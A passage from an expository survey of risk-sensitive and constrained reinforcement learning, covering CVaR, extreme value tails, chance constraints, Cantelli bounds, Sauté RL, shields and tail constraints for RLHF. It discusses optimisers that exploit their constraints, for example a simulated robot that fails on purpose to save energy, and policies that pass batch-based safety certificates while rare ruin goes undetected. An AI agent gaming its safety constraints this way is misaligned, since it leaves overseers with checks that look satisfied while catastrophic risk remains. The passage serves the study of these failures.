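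Averaging the CVaR of separate states underestimates the risk. In the fork example, the gamble has a CVaR of 100 at the fork, but only 2 percent of runs reach it, so the average is 2 instead of 12. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) gives this underestimate as the likely reason one existing method earned the most reward but exceeded the cost thresholds on the paper's navigation tasks.

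The same paper describes earlier CVaR methods, including that of Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, as guaranteeing only local convergence, so training may end at a policy that isn't the best, even though no small change improves it. In the paper's own method, an inner loop finds a good policy for a given set of thresholds like η, while an outer loop learns which thresholds work best. This method provably reaches an optimum when the states and actions are finite. On simulated robots, it earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the thresholds. The tests measured safety as cost per step, so they provide little evidence about extreme runs.

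### Extrapolating from large losses to extreme ones

Training on the tail discards most of the data. With 100 runs and a 5 percent tail, five runs determine the estimate. Zhang trains a hedging agent on synthetic markets and draws extra samples from the tail to stabilise training. A separate layer also enforces hard limits on each trade, so the agent's safety doesn't depend on CVaR alone.

Extreme value theory offers another way to cope with scarce data. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

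P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A larger ξ means a heavier tail, and at ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, fit this distribution to the large losses in a sample and use it to estimate the CVaR of a much smaller tail:

CVaR_α ≈ u + σ/(1−ξ) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

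where s is the share of runs above u divided by α. Their algorithm changes each parameter of the policy slightly, re-estimates CVaR, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. In their experiments, which included hedging a financial option, this did better than averaging the worst runs in the sample.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape. Suppose 5 percent of runs lose more than 10 and σ is 5. The CVaR for the worst 0.01 percent of runs is then:

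| Shape ξ | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 0.25 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 447 |
| 0.9 | about 14,900 |
| 1 or more | infinite |

The estimate of ξ uses only the losses in the sample that exceed a threshold. A high threshold leaves few losses, which makes the estimate noisy, while a low one includes losses to which the theorem may not apply. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold with a series of statistical tests.

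When ξ is 1 or more, the mean loss is infinite, and so is CVaR for a tail of any size. For example, if the probability of losing more than t is 1/t, the worst 5 percent of runs have an infinite mean loss, although value at risk for that tail is finite, at 20. No policy with such a tail could meet a CVaR limit, and CVaR could not rank these policies, just as an average cannot rank policies when ruin counts as an infinite loss.

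Sampled runs don't reveal this, because every finite sample has a finite mean. The program that Davar and colleagues use also prevents its estimate of ξ from getting too close to 1, so that the CVaR estimate doesn't become extremely large, and it uses the sample average if no threshold gives a good fit. These precautions make training more stable, but with them the program would report a finite risk when the true risk is infinite.

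*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distribution in a constraint. Its method, EVO, limits an extreme quantile of cost instead of CVaR. EVO fits the Pareto tail to all runs that cost more than the mean. This gives it more data than a higher threshold would, but the theorem behind the fit is about extremes, and the mean is a low threshold for it. EVO also reuses high-cost samples from earlier policies, multiplying each cost by the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. This correction is standard for estimating a mean, but it can distort a tail. If the new policy is half as likely as the old one to take an action that costs 100, EVO records a cost of 50, although the action would still cost 100.

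All such extrapolation assumes that moderate losses come from the same process as extreme ones. That may be reasonable for a financial portfolio, where a crash is a larger version of an ordinary bad day. The assumption fails for the gate, where every run before the first ruin has a loss of exactly 0, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. If the agent manages a company's records, the distribution of delays from slow queries doesn't indicate how often the agent will erase the only copy.

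### Comparing runs with a safe profile

*SteinGate* checks recent runs against the designer's profile of safe costs rather than fitting the tail. It first clips each run's cost at the limit and divides by the limit, so a run without cost scores 0 and any breach scores 1. The profile specifies the share of runs at 0, the share at 1, and a smooth distribution in between.

The algorithm then calculates a certificate, which is the risk of the safe profile plus a penalty for departures from it. The penalty counts excess breaches, missing zero-cost runs and any mismatch between the two extremes. It measures the mismatch with the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which shows how far a sample is from a chosen distribution without estimating the distribution that produced the sample. If the certificate is within a risk budget, the next update optimises for reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost.

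In tests on four simulated navigation tasks, *SteinGate* defined the tail as runs with a cost above 25. During the last fifth of training, 98.7 to 99.8 percent of its runs stayed within this limit, compared with 25.7 to 77.5 percent under CPO. EVO was about as safe, at 98.8 to 99.7 percent, but earned less reward. On one task, *SteinGate* earned 9.77 in the runs that stayed within the limit, and EVO earned 3.68. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to EVO, because *SteinGate* had to choose several settings that EVO's published code left unspecified.

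Even the safest of these results had about one breach in 500 runs. Because clipping makes all breaches count the same, the method is closer to limiting the probability of failure than to limiting CVaR.

The certificate also relies on very few runs, 16 or 40 per update depending on the task. In version B of the gate example, a batch of 40 would contain a ruin only about 0.4 percent of the time. When a batch has no breaches and its average risk is below that of the safe profile, the program replaces the certificate with the raw sample average. A rare catastrophe would therefore almost always go undetected, and training would continue to optimize for reward.

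*SteinGate* proves that the certificate approaches its true value as the number of runs grows, but the margin is wide for batches this small. At 95 percent confidence, the part of the error bound that comes from counting runs at 0 and 1 is about 0.77 for 16 runs and 0.49 for 40, both well above the risk budget of 0.10.

### Tail constraints for language models

For language models, a run is usually one reply, and the loss is a harmfulness score from a trained cost model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual limit on the expected score with a comparison of whole distributions, based on first-order stochastic dominance. One cost distribution is stochastically smaller than another if, for every threshold t, its probability of a cost above t is no higher. If a policy meets this condition relative to the reference policy, its mean cost, its CVaR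 at every tail size and its value on every other spectral risk measure are also no higher than the reference policy's.

An exact dominance constraint would reject the new policy in both versions of the gate example, because the new policy makes ruin more likely than the reference policy does. The constraint also wouldn't require anyone to choose a tail fraction or a severity. But verifying it for a one-in-10,000 event would take an enormous sample, and many useful policies would fail it because they are slightly worse at some threshold.

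Chittepu and colleagues' method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), therefore uses a looser condition. It ranks the costs of both policies from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and adds up the gaps wherever the new policy's cost is lower. This total must be at least κ. The designer can give the ranks different weights, for example to match CVaR.

The condition counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. Suppose every reply from the reference policy costs 0, while 9,999 of every 10,000 replies from the new policy cost −11 and the other costs 1 million. The improvements average about 11 per reply, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, but the mean cost rises to about 89. Even a limit on expected cost would reject this policy. Weighting the worst 5 percent of replies doesn't help, because nearly all of those also improved. Chittepu and colleagues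 prove that spectral risk falls by at least κ if no rank gets worse, and they report that deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges.

The experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters, and its replies to held-out prompts were scored with the same cost model used in training. The starting model gave safe replies 55 percent of the time, and Safe RLHF, which limits the expected cost, raised this to 93 percent. RAD reached 97 percent with CVaR weights, 94 to 96 percent with weights that rise gradually towards the tail, and 92 percent with equal weights. With weight only near a single quantile, as in value at risk, it reached 88 percent. As expected, the CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost.

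They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two replies was less harmful. The CVaR version won 28.6 percent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9 percent and tied the rest. The win and loss rates each varied by several percentage points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. In the main test, "tail" meant high scores from the cost model, and even the best version gave an unsafe reply about once in 33 attempts.

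Earlier methods train a separate model for each tail fraction α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose the degree of caution while using it. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, adding about 1 percent more parameters. A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. The training objective comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

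They trained on tails of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent and tested on sizes in between. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on a task about avoiding harmful replies. Higher scores are safer, and the models with a fixed tail come from an earlier CVaR method:

| Model | Mean score, worst 20% of replies | Mean score, worst 80% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
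| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on a small tail clearly improved performance on that tail, and in this test it didn't make the broader average worse. The single risk-conditioned model also did about as well as separate models trained for each tail size.

These tails were far too large to isolate a catastrophe. The smallest in training was the worst 10 percent of 32 replies to a prompt, or about three replies. The tests used the worst 20 percent of 64 replies, or about 13. If a model gives a disastrous reply once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 64 would include one about 0.6 percent of the time.

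The method also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This helps when the danger comes from random variation between replies to the same prompt, but it gives no extra protection when the danger comes from the prompt itself. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always leads to a disastrous reply with a loss of 1. The CVaR for that prompt is 1, but the average over prompts is 0.0001, the same as the ordinary expected loss. Pooling all replies before taking the worst 5 percent, as RAD does with CVaR weights, would give 0.002.

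Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to choose α, and suggest that designers restrict users to a range tested for the application. They report that work on energy systems often uses tails of 1 to 10 percent. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, even a 1 percent tail multiplies the expected loss by only 100.

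## The case for bounding the probability of failure

If failure is absolute, what matters is how often it happens. A chance constraint limits that directly:

P(the run fails) ≤ ε

The designer defines failure and chooses ε, the limit on its probability. The designer does not have to quantify how bad ruin is or pick a tail size. In the gate example, a limit of 0.1 percent per run excludes the new policy in version A, which ruins 9.4 percent of runs, but allows the one in version B, which ruins 0.0099 percent.

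When failure incurs a one-time, undiscounted cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, so the argument for chance constraints is largely about whether people should have to choose a probability limit or a penalty size. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, observe that the people responsible for space missions usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. If they set a penalty instead, they learn what failure rate it implies only after optimising. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by comparing its probability of a safe landing with a threshold, which was 91 percent for Spirit and 96 percent for Opportunity.

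### Per step or per run

A per-step chance constraint limits the probability of failing at each step. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of failing at any point in the run. If an agent that has survived so far fails at each step with probability 0.0001, its probability of failing within 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percent. The new policy in version A is almost exactly this case. Its chance of ruin is 0.000099 per step, which satisfies a per-step limit of 0.0001. Holding the risk of a whole run to 0.01 percent would take a per-step limit of about one in 10 million.

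The exact wording of a per-step limit matters. If it applies to the probability of being in an unsafe state at step t, and ruin is permanent, that probability includes every earlier ruin, so the limit at the last step is already a joint limit. If the agent can leave the unsafe set, a probability of 0.01 percent at each of 1,000 steps can give a joint probability anywhere from 0.01 percent, when the same runs are unsafe throughout, to 10 percent, when different runs are unsafe at every step.

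### Optimising under a joint limit

Dynamic programming, the standard way to compute a best policy for a known environment, works backwards from the last step. At each state it adds the immediate penalty to the expected penalty from later steps, so the total must be a sum of per-step terms. The probability of ever failing is not such a sum, because a second failure in the same run adds nothing to it. A risk of failure at step 500 matters only if the run has not already failed, and the current state may not include that information.

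Ono and colleagues replace the probability of failure with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller. They then apply the Lagrangian method, using dynamic programming to compute the best policy for each value of λ. The search for λ usually takes 10 to 30 rounds and ends with a policy that stays within the limit. Tech Briefs, an engineering publication, calls the underlying idea risk allocation. The method divides the permitted risk among the steps and can assign most of it to those where a little risk greatly improves the objective.

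The substitution had little downside in the experiments. On a path-planning task with 50 steps, limits of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent on the probability of failure gave failure rates of 8.05, 0.81 and 0.06 percent in 10,000 simulated runs, though the last figure is based on only six failures.

Ono and colleagues also planned a simulated Mars landing on real terrain, minimising the distance the rover would have to drive afterwards. The expected distance was 638 metres with a risk limit of 1 percent, 645 metres with 0.1 percent and 646 metres with 0.01 percent. Cutting the permitted risk a hundredfold added less than 8 metres because a site with fewer rocks was available nearby. These calculations relied on a hazard map and a known distribution for the disturbances.

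The problem can also be solved exactly. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a failure flag to the state, which makes dynamic programming applicable again. For agents that must also reach a target, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) gives the flag three values: failed, under way and finished. However, the 2023 paper warns that the resulting policies may be "controversial" for many applications.

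### Failing on purpose

Chance constraints are controversial because they permit some failures, and failing can have a lower cost than trying to succeed. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 and always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25 percent, the lowest-cost policy tries in only half of the runs, although trying every time would succeed twice as often.

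The same behaviour appeared in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target with probability 0.6 while using little energy. In four environments, the standard method's failed runs used less than 1 unit of energy on average, and its successful runs used between 9 and 16. In many runs the robot stayed near the start.

That may be acceptable when failure means an overheated office, but an airline should not count the fuel an aircraft saves by crashing. Schmid and colleagues therefore leave the cost of failed runs out of the objective. They also leave out the most expensive successful runs, since the policy could otherwise lower its average by turning expensive runs into failures. With this change, the robot failed only as a side effect of cutting corners, and its successful runs cost between 1 and 24 percent less.

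The revised objective removes the reward for failing, but the robot still uses the failure probability it is allowed, now by taking risky shortcuts. A designer should expect an optimiser to fail as often as the limit permits if it gains anything by doing so.

### Canary

Dynamic programming needs a model of the environment and becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems but has to estimate the probability of failure from runs. The direct way to do this is to score each failed run 1 and every other run 0. At a failure rate of 2 percent, about two runs in a batch of 100 carry any information about failure.

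Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess propose an alternative in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method, Canary (VaR-CPO in an earlier version), limits the probability that a run's total cost C exceeds ℓ. It starts from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²)

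Setting k to ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

ℓ − μ ≥ σ · √(1/ε − 1)

For ε = 0.02, the mean cost must be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint. Every run now contributes to the estimate, because its cost affects the mean and the standard deviation.

The standard deviation depends on the mean of C², which is not a sum of per-step costs. Canary therefore adds the cost accumulated so far, y_t, to the state. Without discounting,

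C² = Σ (c_t² + 2 · y_t · c_t)

For example, costs of 3 and then 4 contribute 9 and 16 + 24, which add up to 49, the square of 7. With the larger state, Canary can estimate both quantities as CPO estimates an expected cost. Each update then falls into one of three cases:

- If some policy within the average KL limit meets both the Cantelli condition and a plain limit on the mean cost, Canary picks the one with the highest estimated reward.
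- If the mean cost can meet its limit but the Cantelli condition is out of reach, the update comes as close to that condition as it can.
- If even the mean cost is too high, the update only reduces the mean.

The last two cases are a recovery mode, in which training ignores reward until the policy is back within its limits.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with ε = 0.02 on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazards. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a small grid and pays for each icy tile. The baselines were PPO, which has no constraint, CPO with failed runs scored 1, and two methods that limit CVaR. The table gives averages over the second half of training, for 30 training runs per method:

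| Method | EcoAnt: failures, reward | PointGoal: failures, reward | IcyLake: failures, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| CPPO (CVaR) | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest failure rate on every task and kept to the 2 percent limit in 82 of its 90 training runs, but it earned less reward than CVaR-CPO throughout. In EcoAnt, its failure rate was only a tenth of the limit. In a separate test on IcyLake with various limits, failure rates settled at between a quarter and half of the limit.

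This caution comes mainly from the inequality, which must hold for even the worst distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. The caution also grows quickly as the allowed failure probability shrinks. For a failure probability of one in a million, the mean would have to be 1,000 standard deviations below the cost limit. Assuming a normal distribution would reduce this to fewer than 5, but the experiments show why that is dangerous. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have underestimated the failure rate by factors of about two million on EcoAnt and 30,000 on PointGoal.

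However, the inequality did not guarantee these results. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every training run settled outside the Cantelli condition. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, distances at which the inequality guarantees only that failure rates are at most 2.6 and 3.8 percent. Canary also inherits a worst-case bound from CPO, but that bound is infinite when costs are undiscounted, as they were in the experiments.

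Canary loses its main advantage when the catastrophe is rare. Tangri and Calliess show that its estimates stay stable under strict limits only if costs are common. At the gate, the only possible cost is ruin. If the cost limit is just below 1, Cantelli's inequality becomes exact and the condition reduces to a ruin probability of at most ε, with no excess caution. But the estimate again depends on counting ruins. In version B, a batch of 1,000 runs would usually contain none, so the estimated mean and standard deviation of the cost would both be zero and the condition would appear to hold.

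### Limiting a quantile

A limit on value at risk is a chance constraint, so other methods train a network to predict a quantile of cost, such as the 99th percentile, and constrain the prediction. The training loss is 0.99 for each unit by which a run's cost exceeds the prediction and 0.01 for each unit by which it falls below. The average loss is lowest when 1 percent of runs have costs above the prediction.

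A percentile is a useful signal when costs vary smoothly, because it rises as the policy approaches the limit. At the gate it gives no warning, because the 99th percentile cost stays at 0 while the ruin rate climbs from 0.001 percent to 0.9 percent, then jumps to 1 once the rate passes 1 percent.

### Safety with probability one

The strictest chance constraint sets ε to zero. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) requires the total cost to stay within a budget d "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The method adds the remaining budget to the state and subtracts each cost as it occurs. Once the total cost exceeds the budget, an infinite penalty replaces the ordinary objective, so a policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability one. Because the method changes only the environment, it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

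A program can't train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite number n. They prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite version as n grows. With any finite n, though, a policy can still trade safety for reward, as it can with any finite penalty. In one of their tasks, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly runs, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced additional ones, which they attribute to numerical problems.

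In the experiments, CPO and a Lagrangian method often met their limit on average while exceeding it in individual runs, even in a deterministic environment. They stayed within the limit from some starting positions but not others. Policies trained with Sauté RL stayed within the limit in every test run on a pendulum task, and Sootla and colleagues describe them as safe with probability one. But each policy had 100 test runs, and a policy that exceeds the limit in 1 percent of runs would pass such a test about 37 percent of the time. On a harder navigation task, a few Sauté RL runs exceeded the limit. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

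Even a proof of safety with probability one covers only the events in its model. The theorem also assumes that a safe policy exists, which may be false when disturbances have no upper limit. In the Mars landing model, for instance, the errors follow a normal distribution, so the lander has some chance of hitting a rock whichever site it aims for, and no policy could meet a failure probability limit of zero.

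A policy may also be unable to rule out ruin completely. Neural networks that choose among a few actions usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so such a policy always has some chance of ruin at the gate. Finally, as with an expected-cost limit, the budget must be smaller than the cost of a single catastrophe.

### Severity beyond the threshold

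Like value at risk, a chance constraint does not measure how far a cost exceeds the threshold. If the constraint allows 2 percent of runs to fail, an optimiser may choose a policy whose failures are all of the most severe kind. Once a run has passed the threshold, the constraint gives the agent no reason to limit further damage.

Defenders of chance constraints can reply that severity stops mattering when the threshold marks ruin. If a crash destroys the aircraft and kills everyone on board, the designer gains nothing by ranking crashes. On this view, averaging over severity is a mistake because it lets less severe crashes offset more frequent ones. The reply is convincing when the threshold separates recoverable harm from a single irreversible outcome, but weaker when irreversible harms differ in size. Losing one customer's records is as final as losing every customer's, but does less harm.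 A designer can then set several limits, such as one in 10,000 for losing any customer's records and one in 100 million for losing them all.

### Risk over many runs and copies

A per-run limit on the probability of failure is little help in judging safety until it is multiplied by the number of runs. If the two Mars landings had been independent and each had only just met its threshold, the chance of losing at least one rover would have been about 13 percent.

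If each run independently fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N runs is

1 − (1−p)^N

To keep this below a lifetime limit L, the limit per run must be

p ≤ 1 − (1−L)^(1/N)

which is close to L/N when L is small. The table applies the first formula to the new policy in version B and the second to a lifetime limit of 1 percent:

| Total number of runs | Chance of at least one ruin in version B | Limit per run for a 1 percent lifetime limit |
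|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 63 percent | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 99.995 percent | 1 in 10 million |

The lifetime limit has to cover every copy of the system. For example, 1,000 copies that each complete 10 runs a day for three years make about 11 million runs. A lifetime limit of 1 percent then allows a failure probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run, or roughly 10⁻¹² per step if a run has 1,000 steps. Later versions must share the same lifetime limit, because a fresh allowance for each would let the total grow with every release. If nobody plans to retire the system, no fixed per-run limit above zero is enough, since the chance of eventual failure approaches certainty. The yearly allowance would have to shrink, for instance from 0.5 percent in the first year to half the previous year's figure in each year after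 that, which adds up to 1 percent.

Copies of one policy may not fail independently, because the same unusual input can reach all of them. Limiting each of N copies to a failure probability of L/N still keeps the chance of any failure at or below L, since the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Shared causes are more dangerous when people rely on one copy to make up for another. Suppose three agents each manage a separate backup and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of erasing it. The chance of losing all three backups is one in a trillion if the agents fail independently, but one in 10,000 if they all fail on the same inputs.

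## The case for constraints at every state

A chance constraint of 0.1 percent per run permits the new policy in version B of the gate example, although that policy takes the ruinous action almost every time it reaches the gate. Some researchers conclude that protection against catastrophe shouldn't depend on how often the opportunity for it arises. They want a state-wise constraint, which must hold at each state separately. A rule against taking the ruinous action at the gate excludes the new policy in both versions, and would still exclude it if the gate came up only once in a trillion steps.

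The simplest rule of this kind is a hard instantaneous constraint, which keeps the cost of every step at or below a threshold. It involves no averaging, but it applies only to the current step. A car speeding towards a cliff doesn't violate the constraint until it goes over the edge, when it is far too late to brake. A useful constraint therefore also has to cover the states from which the agent can no longer avoid harm, and someone has to work out which states those are.

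### How to build a shield

A shield relies on a model to do this. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from two ingredients:

- The safety specification is a condition that a run must never break, such as "the tank never overflows" or "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds". Any violation must show up after a finite number of steps. A program can then translate the condition into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the run and enters an error state at the first violation.
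- The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment. For each state and action, it lists what could happen next. It contains no probabilities and can leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety, but it must include everything relevant that the real environment can do.

Together they define a game between the agent and the environment. On each turn, the environment makes any move the abstraction permits and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the run reaches an error state. Treating the environment as an opponent, although nobody assumes it is hostile, means the result holds whatever the environment does, as long as the abstraction is correct.

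The next task is to find the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid an error for ever. The standard method starts with all the states that are not errors and repeatedly removes those where the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set:

W₀ = all states outside the unsafe set

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ with at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ

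When a round removes nothing, the calculation has reached a fixed point, and the remaining states are the winning region. The shield then permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in that region.

Suppose the gate example also contains an earlier state, the fork. There the agent can start a deletion job that nobody can cancel and that erases the only copy of the records after two countdown steps. It can also decline and carry on as usual. The calculation runs as follows:

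| Round | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ruin | Unsafe by definition |
| 1 | Second countdown step | Every action leads to ruin |
| 2 | First countdown step | Every action leads to the second countdown step |
| 3 | None | The gate, the fork and the ordinary states all have a safe action |

The shield blocks the ruinous action at the gate and keeps the agent from starting the job at the fork. A rule against actions that lead immediately to ruin would apply only at the second countdown step, where the agent has no alternative. The calculation doesn't use how often the agent reaches the gate or the fork, so versions A and B get the same shield. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the policy, so it covers an untrained agent that chooses at random.

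Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent learns to save heating energy without knowing beforehand how energy use depends on the water level, and the shield keeps the tank from overflowing or running dry. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

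A designer can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the agent works even with a policy that can't be retrained. But if a policy is trained with such a shield, it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. The shield then has to stay in place after training. The choice of replacement also affects performance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing shields commonly pick a random safe action or use a fixed fallback. Their shield simulates safe continuations to find a better replacement, and in small grid worlds even a short look-ahead could be enough to identify the best path.

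Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a nonzero chance of a violation and no later choice could remove that chance. Ruling out every nonzero chance is a demanding standard. Suppose that at every ordinary step, whatever the agent does, a disk fault has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the records. Round 1 then removes every ordinary state, round 2 removes the gate, and round 3 removes the fork, which leaves the winning region empty. The designer has to leave the fault out of the model or accept some risk.

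### Shields that accept some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, add probabilities to the model. For each state and action, a program called a model checker calculates risk(s, a), the lowest achievable probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Their δ-shield permits the action if

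δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions. With δ = 0.1, it permits actions up to ten times as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. In the gate example, the disk fault gives the harmless action a risk of about one in a billion over 1,000 steps, while the ruinous action has a risk of 1. Any δ above one in a billion therefore blocks the ruinous action, however rarely the gate comes up.

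This rule does not limit the total risk, because it judges each action on the assumption that the agent will be careful afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two optional shortcuts in a row. Each shortcut has a 10 percent chance of disaster, and there is an unavoidable 10 percent risk at the end. If the agent is careful afterwards, taking a shortcut leads to a 19 percent risk overall, compared with 10 percent for skipping it. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 therefore permits both shortcuts, and an agent that takes both faces a total risk of 27 percent. With ten shortcuts, the total would be 69 percent.

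The weakness also appeared in their experiments. On a power-management task, they set a 1 percent limit on the probability of failure and tested a variant of the δ-shield that uses differences in risk instead of ratios. The shield permitted every action of an agent trained without regard to safety, so the agent failed in 47.9 percent of runs, the same rate as without a shield.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. On the smallest board, with one ghost, the agent won 84 percent of its training games with the shield and 4 percent without it. On the largest board, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

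Jansen and colleagues chose a short horizon because errors in the model accumulate over time, and because the long-run probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does. The short horizon is a serious weakness when harm is irreversible. If the deletion job at the fork took 20 steps, a ten-step shield would calculate a risk of zero for starting it. They also suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress. That is sensible in a game, but if the agent can make progress only by taking a catastrophic risk, the shield would loosen when it was most needed.

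### Budgets that bring frequency back

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do limit the total risk. Their shield attaches a risk budget to each state, starting with the permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Whenever the agent acts, it divides its budget among the possible next states under two conditions:

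1. The mean of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is no higher than the current budget.
2. No state receives less than the lowest probability of failure achievable from there (in practice, a slight overestimate of it).

If the model's safety-relevant probabilities are correct, every policy that obeys these rules stays within the limit during and after training. In tests on small simulated tasks, with limits between 0.1 and 5 percent, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout.

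But the first condition is a weighted average, so the frequency of a state matters again. In version B, the gate comes up with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step. Giving it a budget of 1, which permits certain ruin, uses only 10⁻⁷ of the agent's budget per step, or 0.0001 over the whole run. This is well within a limit of 0.1 percent per run, so the budget shield lets the agent take the ruinous action every time. The δ-shield blocks that action, although it doesn't limit total risk. Only a limit of zero forces the budget shield to protect every state the agent can reach.

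Heck and colleagues prove that any limit strictly between 0 and 1 has another drawback. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, a ruinous action is available in each, and the permitted probability of ruin is 0.5. A policy that takes the ruinous action in only one room meets the limit, whichever room it is, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause ruin.

When the agent chooses the ruinous action in the first room, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the second. Permitting the action in both rooms would allow an unsafe policy, but blocking it in either room would interfere with a policy that meets the limit. No shield can therefore guarantee safety without interfering with some safe policies. With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears because no safe policy takes the ruinous action in either room.

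Their own shields guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, but they block some of its choices. The construction starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adds the agent's past choices one at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield would permit stays within the limit. On a drone-delivery task with about 87,000 states, an agent trained without regard to safety failed 91.2 percent of the time. A classical shield, which permitted only the safest actions, prevented every failure but allowed just 16 percent of the agent's choices. With a limit of 20 percent, a shield built from recorded choices allowed 74.3 percent of them, and the agent failed 20.0 percent of the time, using its entire allowance as optimisers under a chance constraint tend to do.

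### Shields built from data

All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from a simulator. They sample every action in every state of the safety model up to 20,000 times and calculate a range for each probability, with 95 percent confidence that all the ranges contain the true values. The shield then uses the worst probabilities within those ranges.

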